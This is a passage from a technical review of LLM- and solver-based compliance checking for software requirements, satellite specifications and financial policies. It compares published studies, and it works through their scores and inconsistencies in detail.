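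rule: if 0 ≤ s ≤ 2.5, then sync

and a requirement that covers skews only up to 1.5 seconds becomes

requirement: if 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.5, then sync.

To test compliance, the solver looks for a situation in which the requirement holds and the rule does not:

requirement AND NOT rule.

The solver finds such a situation at s = 2, with the processors out of step. Software could behave like this and still satisfy the requirement, so the requirement is too weak. If the requirement covers every skew up to 3.5 seconds, no such situation exists and the requirement complies. If it covers only a skew of exactly 3.5 seconds, the solver again finds s = 2.

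A simpler test is whether the rule and the requirement can both hold, but it misses a lot. The 1.5-second version passes, because software that synchronizes after any skew satisfies both statements. Even a direct contradiction can pass. Suppose a requirement makes start-up stop without synchronizing when the skew exceeds 2 seconds:

if s > 2, then NOT sync.

The requirement and the rule can both hold as long as the skew is at most 2 seconds. The solver reports a contradiction only when somebody adds a fact that triggers both, such as a skew of 2.2 seconds.

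*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* shows how much a test can miss if it checks only whether a specification is satisfiable. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, then put a fault into one requirement at a time. All 64 faulty specifications were still satisfiable, including one that reversed a requirement to disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C. When the solver checked whether each faulty requirement and its original implied each other, it found 63 of the 64 faults. It missed the last because the translation was equivalent to the original, given the variables available. These tests had a correct original for every faulty requirement, whereas a compliance check has only the rule, which may be worded much more generally.

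The stricter test has a drawback too, because unrelated requirements fail it. A requirement to start the watchdog timer does not guarantee that the processors synchronize, so the solver would report a violation. The test makes sense only for a requirement that has a trace link to the rule, or for the whole specification at once. Testing the whole specification would also help reveal omissions. If none of the taxi app's requirements provided for consent, the solver would return a situation in which the app collects data without it.

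Solvers can also find conflicts that arise only among three or more requirements. *Translation Titans, Reasoning Challenges* (Fazelnia, Mirakhorli and Bagheri, 2024) gives an example in which an administrator approves transactions, approving them requires access to a database, and the administrator must not have access to that database. Any two of these requirements can hold together, but not all three. The researchers tested 55 requirements for a broker system, which contained 15 conflicting sets. When GPT-4 translated the requirements and a solver checked them, they found 12 of the sets, including all four with three or more requirements, and raised no false alarms. GPT-4 alone found five sets, only one of which had three or more requirements. Current models would probably do better unaided, but a system that judges one pair at a time would still miss conflicts that involve no conflicting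 pair.

### When the translation is wrong

A solver's proof applies only to the formulas it is given, so a wrong formula can produce a wrong verdict that looks proven. Suppose the model misreads the "maximum 2.5-second power-on skew" as a limit on the skew itself. The rule becomes s ≤ 2.5, and the two versions of the requirement become s ≤ 1.5 and s ≤ 3.5.

| Requirement covers | Verdict with the correct formulas | Verdict with the misread formulas |
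|---|---|---|
| Skews up to 1.5 seconds | Violation, for example at s = 2 | Complies |
| Skews up to 3.5 seconds | Complies | Violation, for example at s = 3 |

The misreading reverses both verdicts, and nothing in the solver's output would reveal it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives a similar example, in which changing > to < alters a formula's meaning but leaves it satisfiable, so the solver returns the same verdict for both versions.

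Some wrong formulas are hard for people to spot as well. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes formulas that look plausible but remain true when the software violates the requirement. The tested models usually succeeded when a requirement had a clear condition and response, but had more trouble with permissions and exclusions. For example, one requirement let only the person who started a call talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many of the formulas covered the speaker but not the listeners, or the reverse.

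Repeating a translation can reveal that it is unstable. In the dialysis study, the model translated each requirement five times, and the solver found that the versions were not all equivalent for 12 of the 64 requirements. For example, two requirements set different thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. The same check could expose the two readings of the altered requirement 008, which differ at s = 2.

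This check can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The researchers also had the model translate the logic back into English and then into logic again. All 64 requirements kept their meaning, but a consistent misreading could pass this check too. The researchers acknowledge that none of their checks directly measures whether a formula matches the original requirement.

### Satellite requirements in temporal logic

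The skew formula doesn't specify the order of events, but many aerospace requirements do. Engineers often write these requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as G for "always", X for "at the next step" and F for "eventually".

*Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents AeroReq2LTL, a system that translates requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL). The researchers tested it on 79 production requirements for attitude-control software that turns a satellite towards the Sun when it has lost its orientation. AeroReq2LTL does not check requirements against regulations, but a logic-based compliance check would need this translation step.

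Experts in aerospace and formal methods independently translated the requirements, then reviewed the results together and agreed on reference formulas as the ground truth. They formalized 76 requirements and excluded three that were general summaries with nothing to check.

Requirement 39 shows how the system works. If the signal from China's BeiDou navigation satellites is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode, the navigation computer must switch to the star tracker immediately. A data dictionary, built from tables in the project's documents, links phrases such as "BeiDou signal" to variables in the software. GPT-4o uses the dictionary to rewrite the requirement in a fixed template. A set of fixed rules then converts the template into a formula:

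G((subMode = INM ∧ flagBD = FALSE ∧ deTCount > 12.8) → flagSTS = TRUE).

This formula means that the star tracker must be on whenever the satellite is in inertial navigation mode, has no BeiDou signal and has a timer above 12.8 seconds. For comparison, Ma and colleagues show the kind of formula that an earlier tool, NL2SPEC, produces. It omits the 12.8-second condition and replaces "immediately" with F, which means "eventually", so software that turned the star tracker on a week later would satisfy it.

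AeroReq2LTL produced 67 correct formulas and 9 wrong ones, plus three for summaries that should have had none. That gives a precision of 85% (67/79) and a recall of 88% (67/76), but these figures measure how well it wrote formulas, not how well it flagged conflicts. GPT-4o with a plain prompt got only 27 formulas right. AeroReq2LTL got 53 right without its dictionary and 41 without its templates. A newer model would probably need less help with the logic, but it would still need to be told that deTCount is the timer.

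Even a careful project can get the direction of an inequality wrong. One dictionary entry represents a condition that must last 44.8 seconds. Ma and colleagues write it as a timer above 44.8 in their text but as a timer of at most 44.8 in a figure.

### A regulation as a program

Code-as-Auditor, a system by Kim and colleagues, translates the regulation instead. It judges an organization's conduct in legal cases, not software requirements, but the rules pose the same problem. GPT-5 turns each article into code that defines when the article applies, what counts as complying with it, and how it affects other articles, if at all, such as by creating an exception. It also writes a checklist of yes/no questions whose answers supply the facts the code needs. A verifier scores the code on five criteria, including logical completeness, and GPT-5 revises it for up to ten rounds.

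For each case, the system breaks the checklist questions into who, what, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers them from the case description as "true", "false" or "no evidence", and the code then computes the verdict.

The "when" question covers the time condition that a language model overlooked in the earlier outsourcing example. An agency had sent facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not disclose this on its website until October 2021. Under Article 26(2) of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), people must be able to look up such information at any time. Code-as-Auditor included a question about whether the agency had disclosed the outsourcing in June 2020. The answer was no, so the code returned a violation.

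Kim and colleagues tested the system on cases under the EU AI Act, the GDPR and PIPA. The PIPA cases are GPT-5 summaries of 406 decisions by the Korean regulator. The table gives F1 scores for finding the violated articles. Qwen2.5-7B judged the cases in every row. Except in the direct prompting row, it used a representation of the law that GPT-5 had written.

| Method | How it represents the law | EU AI Act | GDPR | PIPA |
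|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Not at all | 46.0% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| CI Parameter | Information flows with five attributes | 77.3% | 57.8% | 31.7% |
| Deontic Triplet | Who must or may do what | 69.0% | 43.0% | 29.4% |
| PolicyLR | Combinations of simple true/false statements | 48.0% | 47.0% | 40.1% |
| Semantic FOL | First-order logic | 87.6% | 51.9% | 43.0% |
| Code-as-Auditor | Executable code | 90.7% | 61.2% | 55.3% |

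On PIPA, the improvement over direct prompting came entirely from precision, which rose from about 18% to 42% (calculated from recall and F1). Recall fell from 87.5% to 80.0%, and more than half of the flags were still false alarms.

The comparison with direct prompting is also a little unfair, because the small model read the law without help in one case and had GPT-5's code in the other. On two further legal tests, Kim and colleagues also prompted GPT-5 directly. Code-as-Auditor scored 92.0% on telemarketing rules, against 90.7% for GPT-5 and 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B alone. On tax law it scored 82.7%, against 78.8% for GPT-5 and 81.3% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini, but Code-as-Auditor's score varied by about three points between runs. The code therefore helped a small model greatly, but there is little evidence that it beats a strong model judging the text directly. It may still be useful to a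 company that wants to check many cases cheaply.

The code didn't run at all without the revision loop, but F1 on PIPA was 16.3 points lower after 14 rounds than after ten. Kim and colleagues also state that the loop shows only that the code is well formed, not that it preserves the meaning of the law.

### Financial rules as formulas

Financial rules seem well suited to this approach because many contain explicit numbers. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) translated the law and the facts of 87 enforcement cases from Taiwan's financial regulator into formulas for a solver. The formulas were right at the first attempt in 86.2% of cases. Common errors included leaving out affected clients and writing constraints that contradicted each other.

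In one case, an insurer's own capital was 111% of its risk capital. This put it in level 3 of 4, where the law requires corrective measures. The insurer had submitted an improvement plan but had not carried it out. The solver combined the law, the facts and the statement "no penalty", found that they could not all be true, and reported a violation.

This setup makes it hard to tell how well the method would work on new cases. All 87 cases had ended in penalties, so the test could not reveal false alarms. When the solver found no violation, the system rewrote the formulas until the solver found one, so the final formulas had to match the regulator's decision. Hsia and colleagues also report a perfect score for finding changes that would make a case legal, but they measured it against the solver's own answers.

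In the insurer's case, the solver suggested only one change, carrying out the plan, although the formulas for level 3 require two more measures, "person_removed" and "asset_approved". The listed facts mention neither, and the system leaves unmentioned facts open, so the solver could assume that the insurer had taken both measures. The same treatment could hide an omission in a requirement specification.

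Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, translate financial rules for a different purpose, to generate test cases for finished software. Their system, RAFT, tries to supply what regulations leave unstated, such as which details a trading rule needs before anyone can test it. GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each propose a model of the field, with elements such as "Price" and "Quantity", and RAFT keeps the elements that at least two of them propose. The three LLMs also propose a formal notation and criteria for what is testable. RAFT combines all of these suggestions, because a missing condition seems worse than an extra one.

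One rule of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) defines a "block" as at least 10,000 shares or stock with a market value of at least $200,000. Shortened, RAFT's version is

IF block trade AND quantity ≥ 10,000 shares OR price ≥ $200,000 THEN succeed.

The formula has at least two problems. First, the market value of a block is the price of a share times the number of shares. An order for 5,000 shares at $50 is worth $250,000 and counts as a block, but the formula excludes it if "price" means the price of one share. Second, most programming languages evaluate AND before OR, so the price condition alone would be enough for success, whether or not the order was a block trade. RAFT's notation may group the conditions differently, but a reader would have to check.

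On 19 financial documents, RAFT's formal requirements matched the experts' versions with a word-level F1 of 86.8%. For the test cases, Xue and colleagues used the rules of six stock exchanges, including the NYSE, with real test cases from industry as the ground truth. Average F1 was 91.7% for RAFT, 93.9% for human experts, 68.1% for an earlier system, LLM4Fin, and 21.9% for the three models when they wrote tests directly from the rules. RAFT's lead over LLM4Fin was 23.6 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 34.7%. RAFT took 2.5 hours, including expert review, compared with 5.7 hours for the experts working by hand. The results suggest that formalizing a rule first can help a great deal, though generating tests is a different task from finding violations in a specification.

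### Vague words

A rule that requires "adequate" protection for passwords has no obvious formula. The team can replace "adequate" with something precise, such as a particular kind of encryption. The solver can then check the requirement, but only against the team's interpretation, which a regulator may not share. Or the team can keep "adequate" as a yes/no variable, but then a person or a language model, not the solver, has to decide whether the protection is adequate, which is the point most likely to cause a dispute.

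Code-as-Auditor takes the second course in practice, since a language model answers its checklist. This can still help by narrowing the question. In one PIPA case, an organization had to notify people of a data breach "without delay". It notified them shortly after receiving the results of an investigation, but the police had told it about the breach four months earlier. The system counted from the police report and found a violation. If the delay had been three days, someone would still have had to decide whether that counted as "without delay".

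RAFT tries to make vague requirements more precise and passes those it can't fix to an expert. It treats one NYSE rule as untestable because the rule refers to the "Core Bond Trading Session" without giving its hours. Xue and colleagues found 77.6% of the requirements suitable for automated testing.

### The work of building a shared vocabulary

Translation can save a lot of repeated judging. The broker's articles and requirements would need 136 translations. A program could then compare every pair with very little computation. An engineer could also review each formula once, instead of reading a new explanation for every pair.

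But the formulas have to use the same variables. If an article becomes "customer_notified" and a requirement becomes "user_informed", the solver treats them as unrelated facts. Fazelnia and colleagues found that GPT-4 was inconsistent with words such as "allow" and "permit", so they gave it rules for standardizing terms. The dialysis study used a fixed list of 85 variables. Ma and colleagues built a dictionary of variables for the satellite software, starting from eight older projects. Aerospace engineers reviewed it by hand, partly to separate variables with similar names, such as flagSP and flagSPS.

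Rewriting requirements in fixed sentence templates takes less work than translating them into logic. In *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi had GPT-5.4 rewrite requirements from ARINC-653, an avionics standard for real-time operating systems, as conditions followed by a single action. With eight examples in the prompt, the model scored 0.75 and 0.83 out of 1 on two parts of the standard. The score combines splitting the requirements, choosing the template and filling it in, and it was strict enough to count "error" as wrong where the reference had "detected error". Giving the model a formal description of the field instead of ordinary text improved the scores by only 2.8% and 1.5%, which Darif and colleagues considered too little to justify the effort of building one.

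The satellite dictionary made a much larger difference, probably because a formula needs exact variable names, while a template can keep the document's wording. A team that doesn't want to model a whole regulation could start with its numerical limits, whose formulas are short enough for an engineer to read.

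## How well it has worked in finance and aerospace

Masoudifard and colleagues' system uses no formulas or solver, so its verdicts come directly from the language model. The researchers tried twelve versions on each test set, combining two search methods (plain RAG and Graph-RAG), two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini) and three prompts. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the parts of the system.

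### The 24 results

The table gives precision (P), recall (R) and F1 for violations, in percent. "Direct" is the short question, and "committee" is the prompt that has the model play three agents and an arbiter.

| Search and model | Prompt | Broker P | Broker R | Broker F1 | X-38 P | X-38 R | X-38 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 50.4 | 80.6 | 62.0 | 45.1 | 75.9 | 56.6 |
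| | Chain of thought | 51.3 | 81.9 | 63.1 | 51.2 | 78.6 | 62.0 |
| | Committee | 52.6 | 83.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| Plain RAG, GPT-4o | Direct | 60.2 | 73.6 | 66.3 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 64.5 |
| | Chain of thought | 59.1 | 72.2 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| | Committee | 62.2 | 77.8 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| Graph-RAG, GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 62.8 | 90.8 | 74.2 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 65.4 |
| | Chain of thought | 64.9 | 93.8 | 76.7 | 55.4 | 94.4 | 69.9 |
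| | Committee | 67.4 | 94.1 | 78.5 | 56.7 | 94.4 | 70.8 |
| Graph-RAG, GPT-4o | Direct | 76.7 | 83.6 | 80.0 | 60.5 | 85.2 | 70.8 |
| | Chain of thought | 79.7 | 86.8 | 83.1 | 73.5 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| | Committee | 84.5 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 94.4 | 87.9 |

Graph-RAG with GPT-4o and the committee prompt had the highest F1 on both sets. Even the weakest version, plain RAG with GPT-4o-mini and the direct prompt, did much better than flagging every pair, which would give an F1 of 46.7% on the broker set and 22.8% on the X-38 set.

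### What the search and the prompt each add

The next table separates the two effects for GPT-4o. Each row changes one part of the system and keeps the other fixed.

| Change | Broker F1 | X-38 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG to Graph-RAG, with the committee prompt | 69.1 to 86.3 (+17.2) | 75.6 to 87.9 (+12.3) |
| Plain RAG to Graph-RAG, with the direct prompt | 66.3 to 80.0 (+13.8) | 64.5 to 70.8 (+6.3) |
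| Direct to committee prompt, with Graph-RAG | 80.0 to 86.3 (+6.3) | 70.8 to 87.9 (+17.2) |
| Direct to committee prompt, with plain RAG | 66.3 to 69.1 (+2.9) | 64.5 to 75.6 (+11.1) |

The search mattered more than the prompt on the broker set, but less on the X-38 set. This is probably because only the X-38 documents share a vocabulary, so a plain similarity search returns the wrong text more often on the broker set. The hard part on the X-38 set is noticing that one word or number has changed, and listing the conditions separately should help with that. With only two test sets, this explanation is plausible but unproven.

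Each improvement also helped more when the other was already in place, since finding the right article doesn't help much unless the model also analyzes it carefully, and vice versa. The graph's share of the total gain therefore depends on which improvement is added first. On the broker set, GPT-4o's F1 rose by 20 points from the simplest version to the best one. Graph-RAG accounts for 14 of those points if it is added first and 17 if it is added second.

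The counts here are calculated from the reported percentages. On the broker set with the committee prompt, Graph-RAG cut GPT-4o's false alarms from 34 to 11. On the X-38 set with Graph-RAG, the committee prompt cut them from 30 to 11, while violations found rose only from 46 to 51. In both cases precision rose by about 22 points and recall by about 10. The expensive parts of the system, Graph-RAG and the committee prompt, therefore helped mostly by removing false alarms.

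The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because each score comes from a single run. For example, with plain RAG on the broker set, chain of thought scored slightly below the direct prompt, a difference of one violation found and one false alarm.

### Why the smaller model flags more

In almost every comparison, GPT-4o-mini had higher recall and lower precision than GPT-4o because it flagged more pairs. With Graph-RAG and the committee prompt, it flagged 95 broker pairs where GPT-4o flagged 71, and 90 X-38 pairs where GPT-4o flagged 62.

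Raising more flags can be reasonable if some of them are real violations, as four of the 24 additional flags on the broker set were. On the X-38 set, GPT-4o-mini was simply less accurate than GPT-4o, because it found the same number of violations, 51 of 54, but raised 28 more false alarms.

Masoudifard and colleagues suggest that weaker models take a more "holistic" view, but that explanation is vague. The smaller model may have trouble telling which differences between a requirement and its reference text matter. The two rarely match word for word, so the model has to determine whether each difference breaks the rule. If it treats most differences as violations, it will catch nearly all the seeded violations, which someone created by changing the wording, but it will also flag many harmless paraphrases.

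The longer prompts reduced false alarms less in the smaller model. On the X-38 set with Graph-RAG, moving from the direct prompt to the committee cut GPT-4o-mini's false alarms from 49 to 39 and GPT-4o's from 30 to 11.

### Totals that do not match

Working out the counts also shows that the broker recall of 80.56%, which fits 72 violations instead of 68, is not the only score with the wrong total. Fourteen of the 24 results fit the stated number of violations or miss it by one, but the other ten show clear differences:

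| Results | Violations stated | Violations the scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| Broker, plain RAG, all six | 68 | 72 |
| Broker, Graph-RAG, GPT-4o-mini, direct and chain of thought | 68 | 65 |
| Broker, Graph-RAG, GPT-4o, direct | 68 | 67 |
| Broker, the other three Graph-RAG results | 68 | 68 |
| X-38, plain RAG, chain of thought, both models | 54 | 56 |
| X-38, the other ten | 54 | 54 |

These unexplained differences mean that plain RAG and Graph-RAG may not have been tested on the same pairs from the broker set, which would in principle be a serious flaw in the comparison.

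Four violations can't account for a 17-point lead if the 72 violations include the stated 68 and the tests are otherwise the same. Suppose the other four were not really violations. If plain RAG had flagged all four, its best F1 with GPT-4o would fall from 69.1% to 65.8%. If it had flagged none of them, its F1 would rise to 70.9%. Graph-RAG's lead would then be between 15 and 21 points. If the two tests used quite different pairs, no such calculation is possible.

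Smaller leads are less reliable. With Graph-RAG and GPT-4o-mini on the broker set, the committee prompt beat chain of thought by 1.8 points, but the chain-of-thought score implies a total of only 65 violations. The lead could disappear depending on what happened to the other three. The committee prompt's 17-point gain on the X-38 set is unaffected, because both scores are consistent with a total of 54 violations.

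The requirement counts in the test of the search also don't match. Masoudifard and colleagues give a combined total of 206 for the two sets, but the broker's 106 and the X-38's 105 add up to 211. A difference of five would probably not change the coverage curve much, but the researchers used that curve to choose the similarity threshold for all 24 results, so it would be good to know which total is right.

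### Two models and a referee

*A Multi-Agent RAG Framework for Regulatory Compliance Checking of Software Requirements*, by Das, Deb and colleagues, describes a later system for the same task, covering regulations that include the GDPR. Two models from different developers, Mixtral 8x7B and Command R+, each check the requirement specification and write a report. A third model, Claude 3 Opus, compares the reports. If only one model flagged a requirement, Claude evaluates the reason and, if the reason seems valid, prompts the other model to check the requirement again.

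This is closer to a real committee than the prompt in which GPT-4o writes all the parts. It can catch a violation that one model missed, but not one that both missed.

Das and colleagues' evaluation is hard to compare with the broker and X-38 results. They used about 5,200 question-and-answer pairs about regulations and specifications, which Claude 3 Opus drafted and five people checked. They measured whether the search found the necessary text, whether the text it found was relevant, whether the answer agreed with that text, and whether the answer addressed the question. They also collected user feedback. A system could do well on all four measures and still miss violations, because answering a question about the right to erasure is easier than noticing that a requirement omits it.

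### Auditing company reports

Financial auditors do a similar task when they compare passages in a company's financial report with the rules of an accounting standard. The report takes the place of the requirement specification. In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025) tested six models on this task: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4. The models date from around 2023, when the team first presented the work.

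An earlier tool picks out the five passages most relevant to each rule, and a language model is then used to judge whether those passages comply with it. Auditors at PwC Germany supplied the correct answers used for comparison. One test set had 100 rules from IFRS, the international accounting standards. The auditors had answered "no" for 82 of them, "yes" for 17 and "unclear" for one.

The largest Llama 2 model had the best F1 for "no", 87.5%, with a precision of 80.2% and a recall of 96.3%. Berger and colleagues call this performance outstanding, but a program that always answered "no" would have an F1 of 90.1%, because so many of the correct answers were "no".

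The model was doing almost the same thing as that program. Its scores are consistent with finding 77 of 80 violations (not 82) and raising 19 false alarms, so it answered "no" for 96 of the 100 rules. Its overall score confirms this. It averages the F1 for each label, weighted by how common the label is, and comes to exactly 70.0%, which is the F1 for "no" (87.5%) multiplied by that label's weight (80%). The model therefore earned no credit for rules that the company had followed. The highest overall score of any model was 77.6%, compared with 71.1% for always answering "no".

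The second set, with 120 rules from the German commercial code (HGB), is a better test because its four labels are more evenly distributed. GPT-4 reached an overall score of 75.6% with its best prompt, and no other model reached 50%. The rules and reports were in German, which the Llama 2 models handled so badly that some of their answers were unusable. No model recognized the cases that the auditors had labelled "unclear".

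Elaborate prompts helped much less consistently than on the broker and X-38 sets. GPT-4's best HGB score came from a prompt with three imaginary experts and a worked example, which resembles the committee prompt. But its two chain-of-thought prompts scored only about 40%, while a plain question scored 66.7%. On the English IFRS set, GPT-4 did best with chain of thought. As printed, the chain-of-thought prompts end with the start of the answer, which may have left the model little room to reason first.

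A single word in the prompt could also sharply lower GPT-3.5's score. As printed, two of the prompts contain the same worked example with opposite answers. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on the IFRS set when the example's answer was "yes" and 35.2% when it was "no". GPT-4's score barely changed.

Berger and colleagues were not confident in models used without further training. Bell, Leonhard and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Compliance Checks*, trained models on examples of the audit task. They report that the trained models did better than the general ones, and that smaller models, which cost less to run, also showed promise.

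### Comparing a bank's policies with the law

A bank has to update its internal policies when financial regulations change. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a system that looks for obligations that those policies meet only partly or not at all. The system covers rules from the American securities regulator (SEC), the EU's rules for financial markets (MiFID II) and the international rules on bank capital (Basel III).

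The system first extracts each obligation from the regulation, including who must do what and under which conditions. It then looks for the policy clause that best matches each obligation. If the match is weak, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 classifies the policy as compliant or as having a partial or full gap.

The researchers tested it on 423 pairs of obligations and policies from one financial institution: 210 compliant, 128 with partial gaps and 85 with full gaps. F1 was 93.2% for compliant pairs, 83.7% for partial gaps and 81.5% for full gaps. These scores show that the headline F1 of 87.7% is the share of all pairs given the right label, about 371 of 423. It includes credit for compliant pairs, so it measures something different from the 87.9% on the X-38 set.

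A fairer comparison with the X-38 result counts both kinds of gap as violations and doesn't count mistaking one kind for the other as an error. The published scores for compliant pairs then imply a recall of about 92%, a precision of about 94% and an F1 of about 93%. That is a good result, but half of the pairs were violations, so a program that flagged every pair would have an F1 of 67%.

GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the main measure with ordinary retrieval and 81.4% with none. Adding a graph to the GPT-4o system raised its score by 2.2 points. This is much less than the 17-point gain on the broker set, even though Guo and colleagues had built their graph carefully and an expert judged 94.7% of a sample of its links correct. The two studies used different measures and different baselines. Guo and colleagues' ordinary retrieval combined keyword search with embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small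 model that they had trained further on 50,000 pairs of regulatory passages. Masoudifard and colleagues used the same model without further training. A graph probably adds less when the search it replaces is already good.

The 87.7% score also depends on people having already extracted the obligations correctly. When the system had to extract them itself from 150 documents, the score fell to 83.4%. Most of the loss came from marking the wrong beginning or end of a phrase, such as the name of the institution that a rule applies to. The broker test had a similar advantage, since two engineers refined the specification by hand before the system processed it.

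Of the missed gaps the researchers examined, 35% involved obligations that the regulation implies but doesn't state. Another 29% required following three or more cross-references, and 21% existed only under one country's version of the rule.

The system transferred fairly well to a second bank, in Europe. It scored 84.1% on 87 pairs, and 86.3% after the researchers adjusted the matching step with 50 examples.

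### Four months of use at a financial institution

Guo and colleagues also ran the system alongside the usual manual process at a financial institution from October 2025 to January 2026. This is rare evidence about real violations, which nobody had seeded. The system processed 9,847 regulatory updates and flagged 1,243 possible gaps. Analysts confirmed 1,127 of them, which gives a precision of 90.7%. The manual process found 47 gaps that the system had missed, so

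estimated recall = 1,127 / (1,127 + 47) = 96.0%.

The recall figure is an estimate because nobody knows how many gaps both the system and the analysts missed. Guo and colleagues calculate that recall would still be at least 95.6% if the analysts found only 90% of the gaps. But this assumes that the system and the analysts miss gaps more or less independently, and obligations that a regulation only implies are probably hard for both to find. Of the 47 gaps the system missed, 14 were implied obligations under MiFID II, and 23 involved chains of amendments to Basel III. If the analysts also tend to miss these kinds of gaps, the true recall is lower.

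The system did find 24 gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged, which is useful whatever the exact recall.

For this trial, the researchers used a setting meant to miss fewer gaps. They report that, on the test set, it raised recall for full gaps from 79.8% to 91.2% and lowered precision from 83.2% to 72.8%. These figures are difficult to accept. The recall scores at this setting imply that about 93% of all pairs received the right label. But if each pair receives one label, that share is a weighted average of the precision scores for the three labels, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, 88.4%. The institution's results do not depend on these figures, but another bank should not rely on them to choose its own setting.

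### Finding the rules that apply to a financial product

Checking a product against a regulation first requires deciding which articles apply to it. OwnYourAI's *RegAnaCheck*, a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, describes a tool for this step. The tool extracts the obligations in each article and compares them with a description of the product. Experts then specify which functions the product lacks, and the tool removes articles that apply only to those functions.

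The tests used a large financial software product and the EU regulations on derivatives (EMIR), securities depositories (CSDR) and data protection (GDPR). The tool found every article that applied and reduced the amount experts had to review by 33% on average. General research tools from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google missed applicable articles, particularly those with indirect obligations.

This step needs a recall of 100%, because nobody will check a product against an article that the tool has excluded. But OwnYourAI does not give the number of applicable articles, and a perfect score on a small number is weak evidence. For example, a tool with a true recall of 84% could still find 20 out of 20. The test also doesn't show how well the tool would find violations, since it doesn't cover whether the product complies.

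### Aerospace requirements

The German Aerospace Center study by Ben Slimene and colleagues is about ambiguous and untestable requirements. The models assess the wording of each requirement but don't compare it with a regulation. All 225 requirements are for a fictional space mission, because real ones are usually confidential and often export-controlled.

For DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 3.3, the published misses, false alarms and correlation scores (MCC) fit a total of about 90 ambiguous requirements. On that assumption, the two models compare as follows:

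| Model | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 75 | 15 | 31 | 71% | 83% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 | 30 | 60 | 5 | 86% | 33% | 48% |

Both models had the same prompt and settings, so a team that switched from the better one to the other would miss four times as many problems. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came close to DeepSeek, with MCC scores of about 0.55 compared with DeepSeek's 0.59. On testability, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek did best, and Llama again missed the most problems.

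Results also varied within the single imaginary project. The F1 score for ambiguity was around 90% on requirements for the power and electrical systems, which contain many units and numerical limits. It was lower on requirements for the thermal system and the whole spacecraft, where a sentence often depends on the text around it. A single score for a whole specification can therefore hide sections where the model does badly.

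Ben Slimene and colleagues first tried having the language model do everything, including reading the documents and following the trace links between them. The prompts became too long, the cost rose, and the model hallucinated more. In the final version, an ordinary program checks the trace links. It found six requirements that named no higher-level requirement and three that named one that did not exist. It also found all four duplicate requirement numbers. These checks only compare identifiers, so a language model would add little. The team leaves checking requirements against the European space standards themselves to future work.

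People who work on aerospace technology also have to comply with export controls. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether British export controls applied to 50 research projects from many fields, and checked the answers against a compliance officer's judgments. GPT-4o's F1 ranged from 61% to 71%, depending on how the question was worded. When the researchers also gave it the official list of controlled goods, its F1 ranged from 65% to 75%, but its average accuracy stayed at about 73%. A long list of technical goods may help a model less than a single passage that states the rule.

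Models may struggle in aerospace partly because the subject itself is hard. A 2025 benchmark tests models on aerospace software with 6,696 questions based on industrial material, books and research. Some of the questions involve tables and formulas as well as text. Five open models did poorly on their own. Retrieval helped a great deal with questions about text, and worked examples helped most of the models. In a separate trial, junior engineers benefited most from the answers. Answering a question about a requirement is easier than finding a violation in it, because finding a violation also involves working out what to look for.

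## Which flags are unreliable and why

An F1 score counts all violations equally, but a model that reliably detects a changed number may miss a missing consent step. Most of the harder errors have one of five causes: the requirement omits something, the rule depends on other articles, nobody has written down the knowledge needed to apply the rule, the rule is out of date or missing, or the rule differs between countries.

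### Altered numbers and direct contradictions

Flags are most reliable when the requirement and the reference text make incompatible statements about the same thing, because the model then has all the evidence in its prompt. The 54 seeded violations in the X-38 set were of this kind, and the best GPT-4o system found 51 of them. A reviewer can also check such a flag quickly by comparing the two statements and checking which side of the limit the rule allows.

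Even an obvious violation can go unflagged if the model receives the wrong rule. Das and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a requirement to store passwords in plain text. A system that retrieved only general guidance on data storage might fail to flag this requirement, because it breaks a different rule, Article 32 of the GDPR, on security. A reviewer who knows the law could notice that the system's explanation never cites Article 32.

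### Omissions

Another example is a requirement that an online shop store user data in a secure database with industry-standard encryption. The requirement doesn't specify how long the shop keeps the data or how customers can see, correct or erase it. Nothing in it contradicts the GDPR, so the model has to work out what is missing.

Guo and colleagues examined only 17 gaps in bank policies that their system missed. The largest group involved obligations that the regulation implies but does not state.

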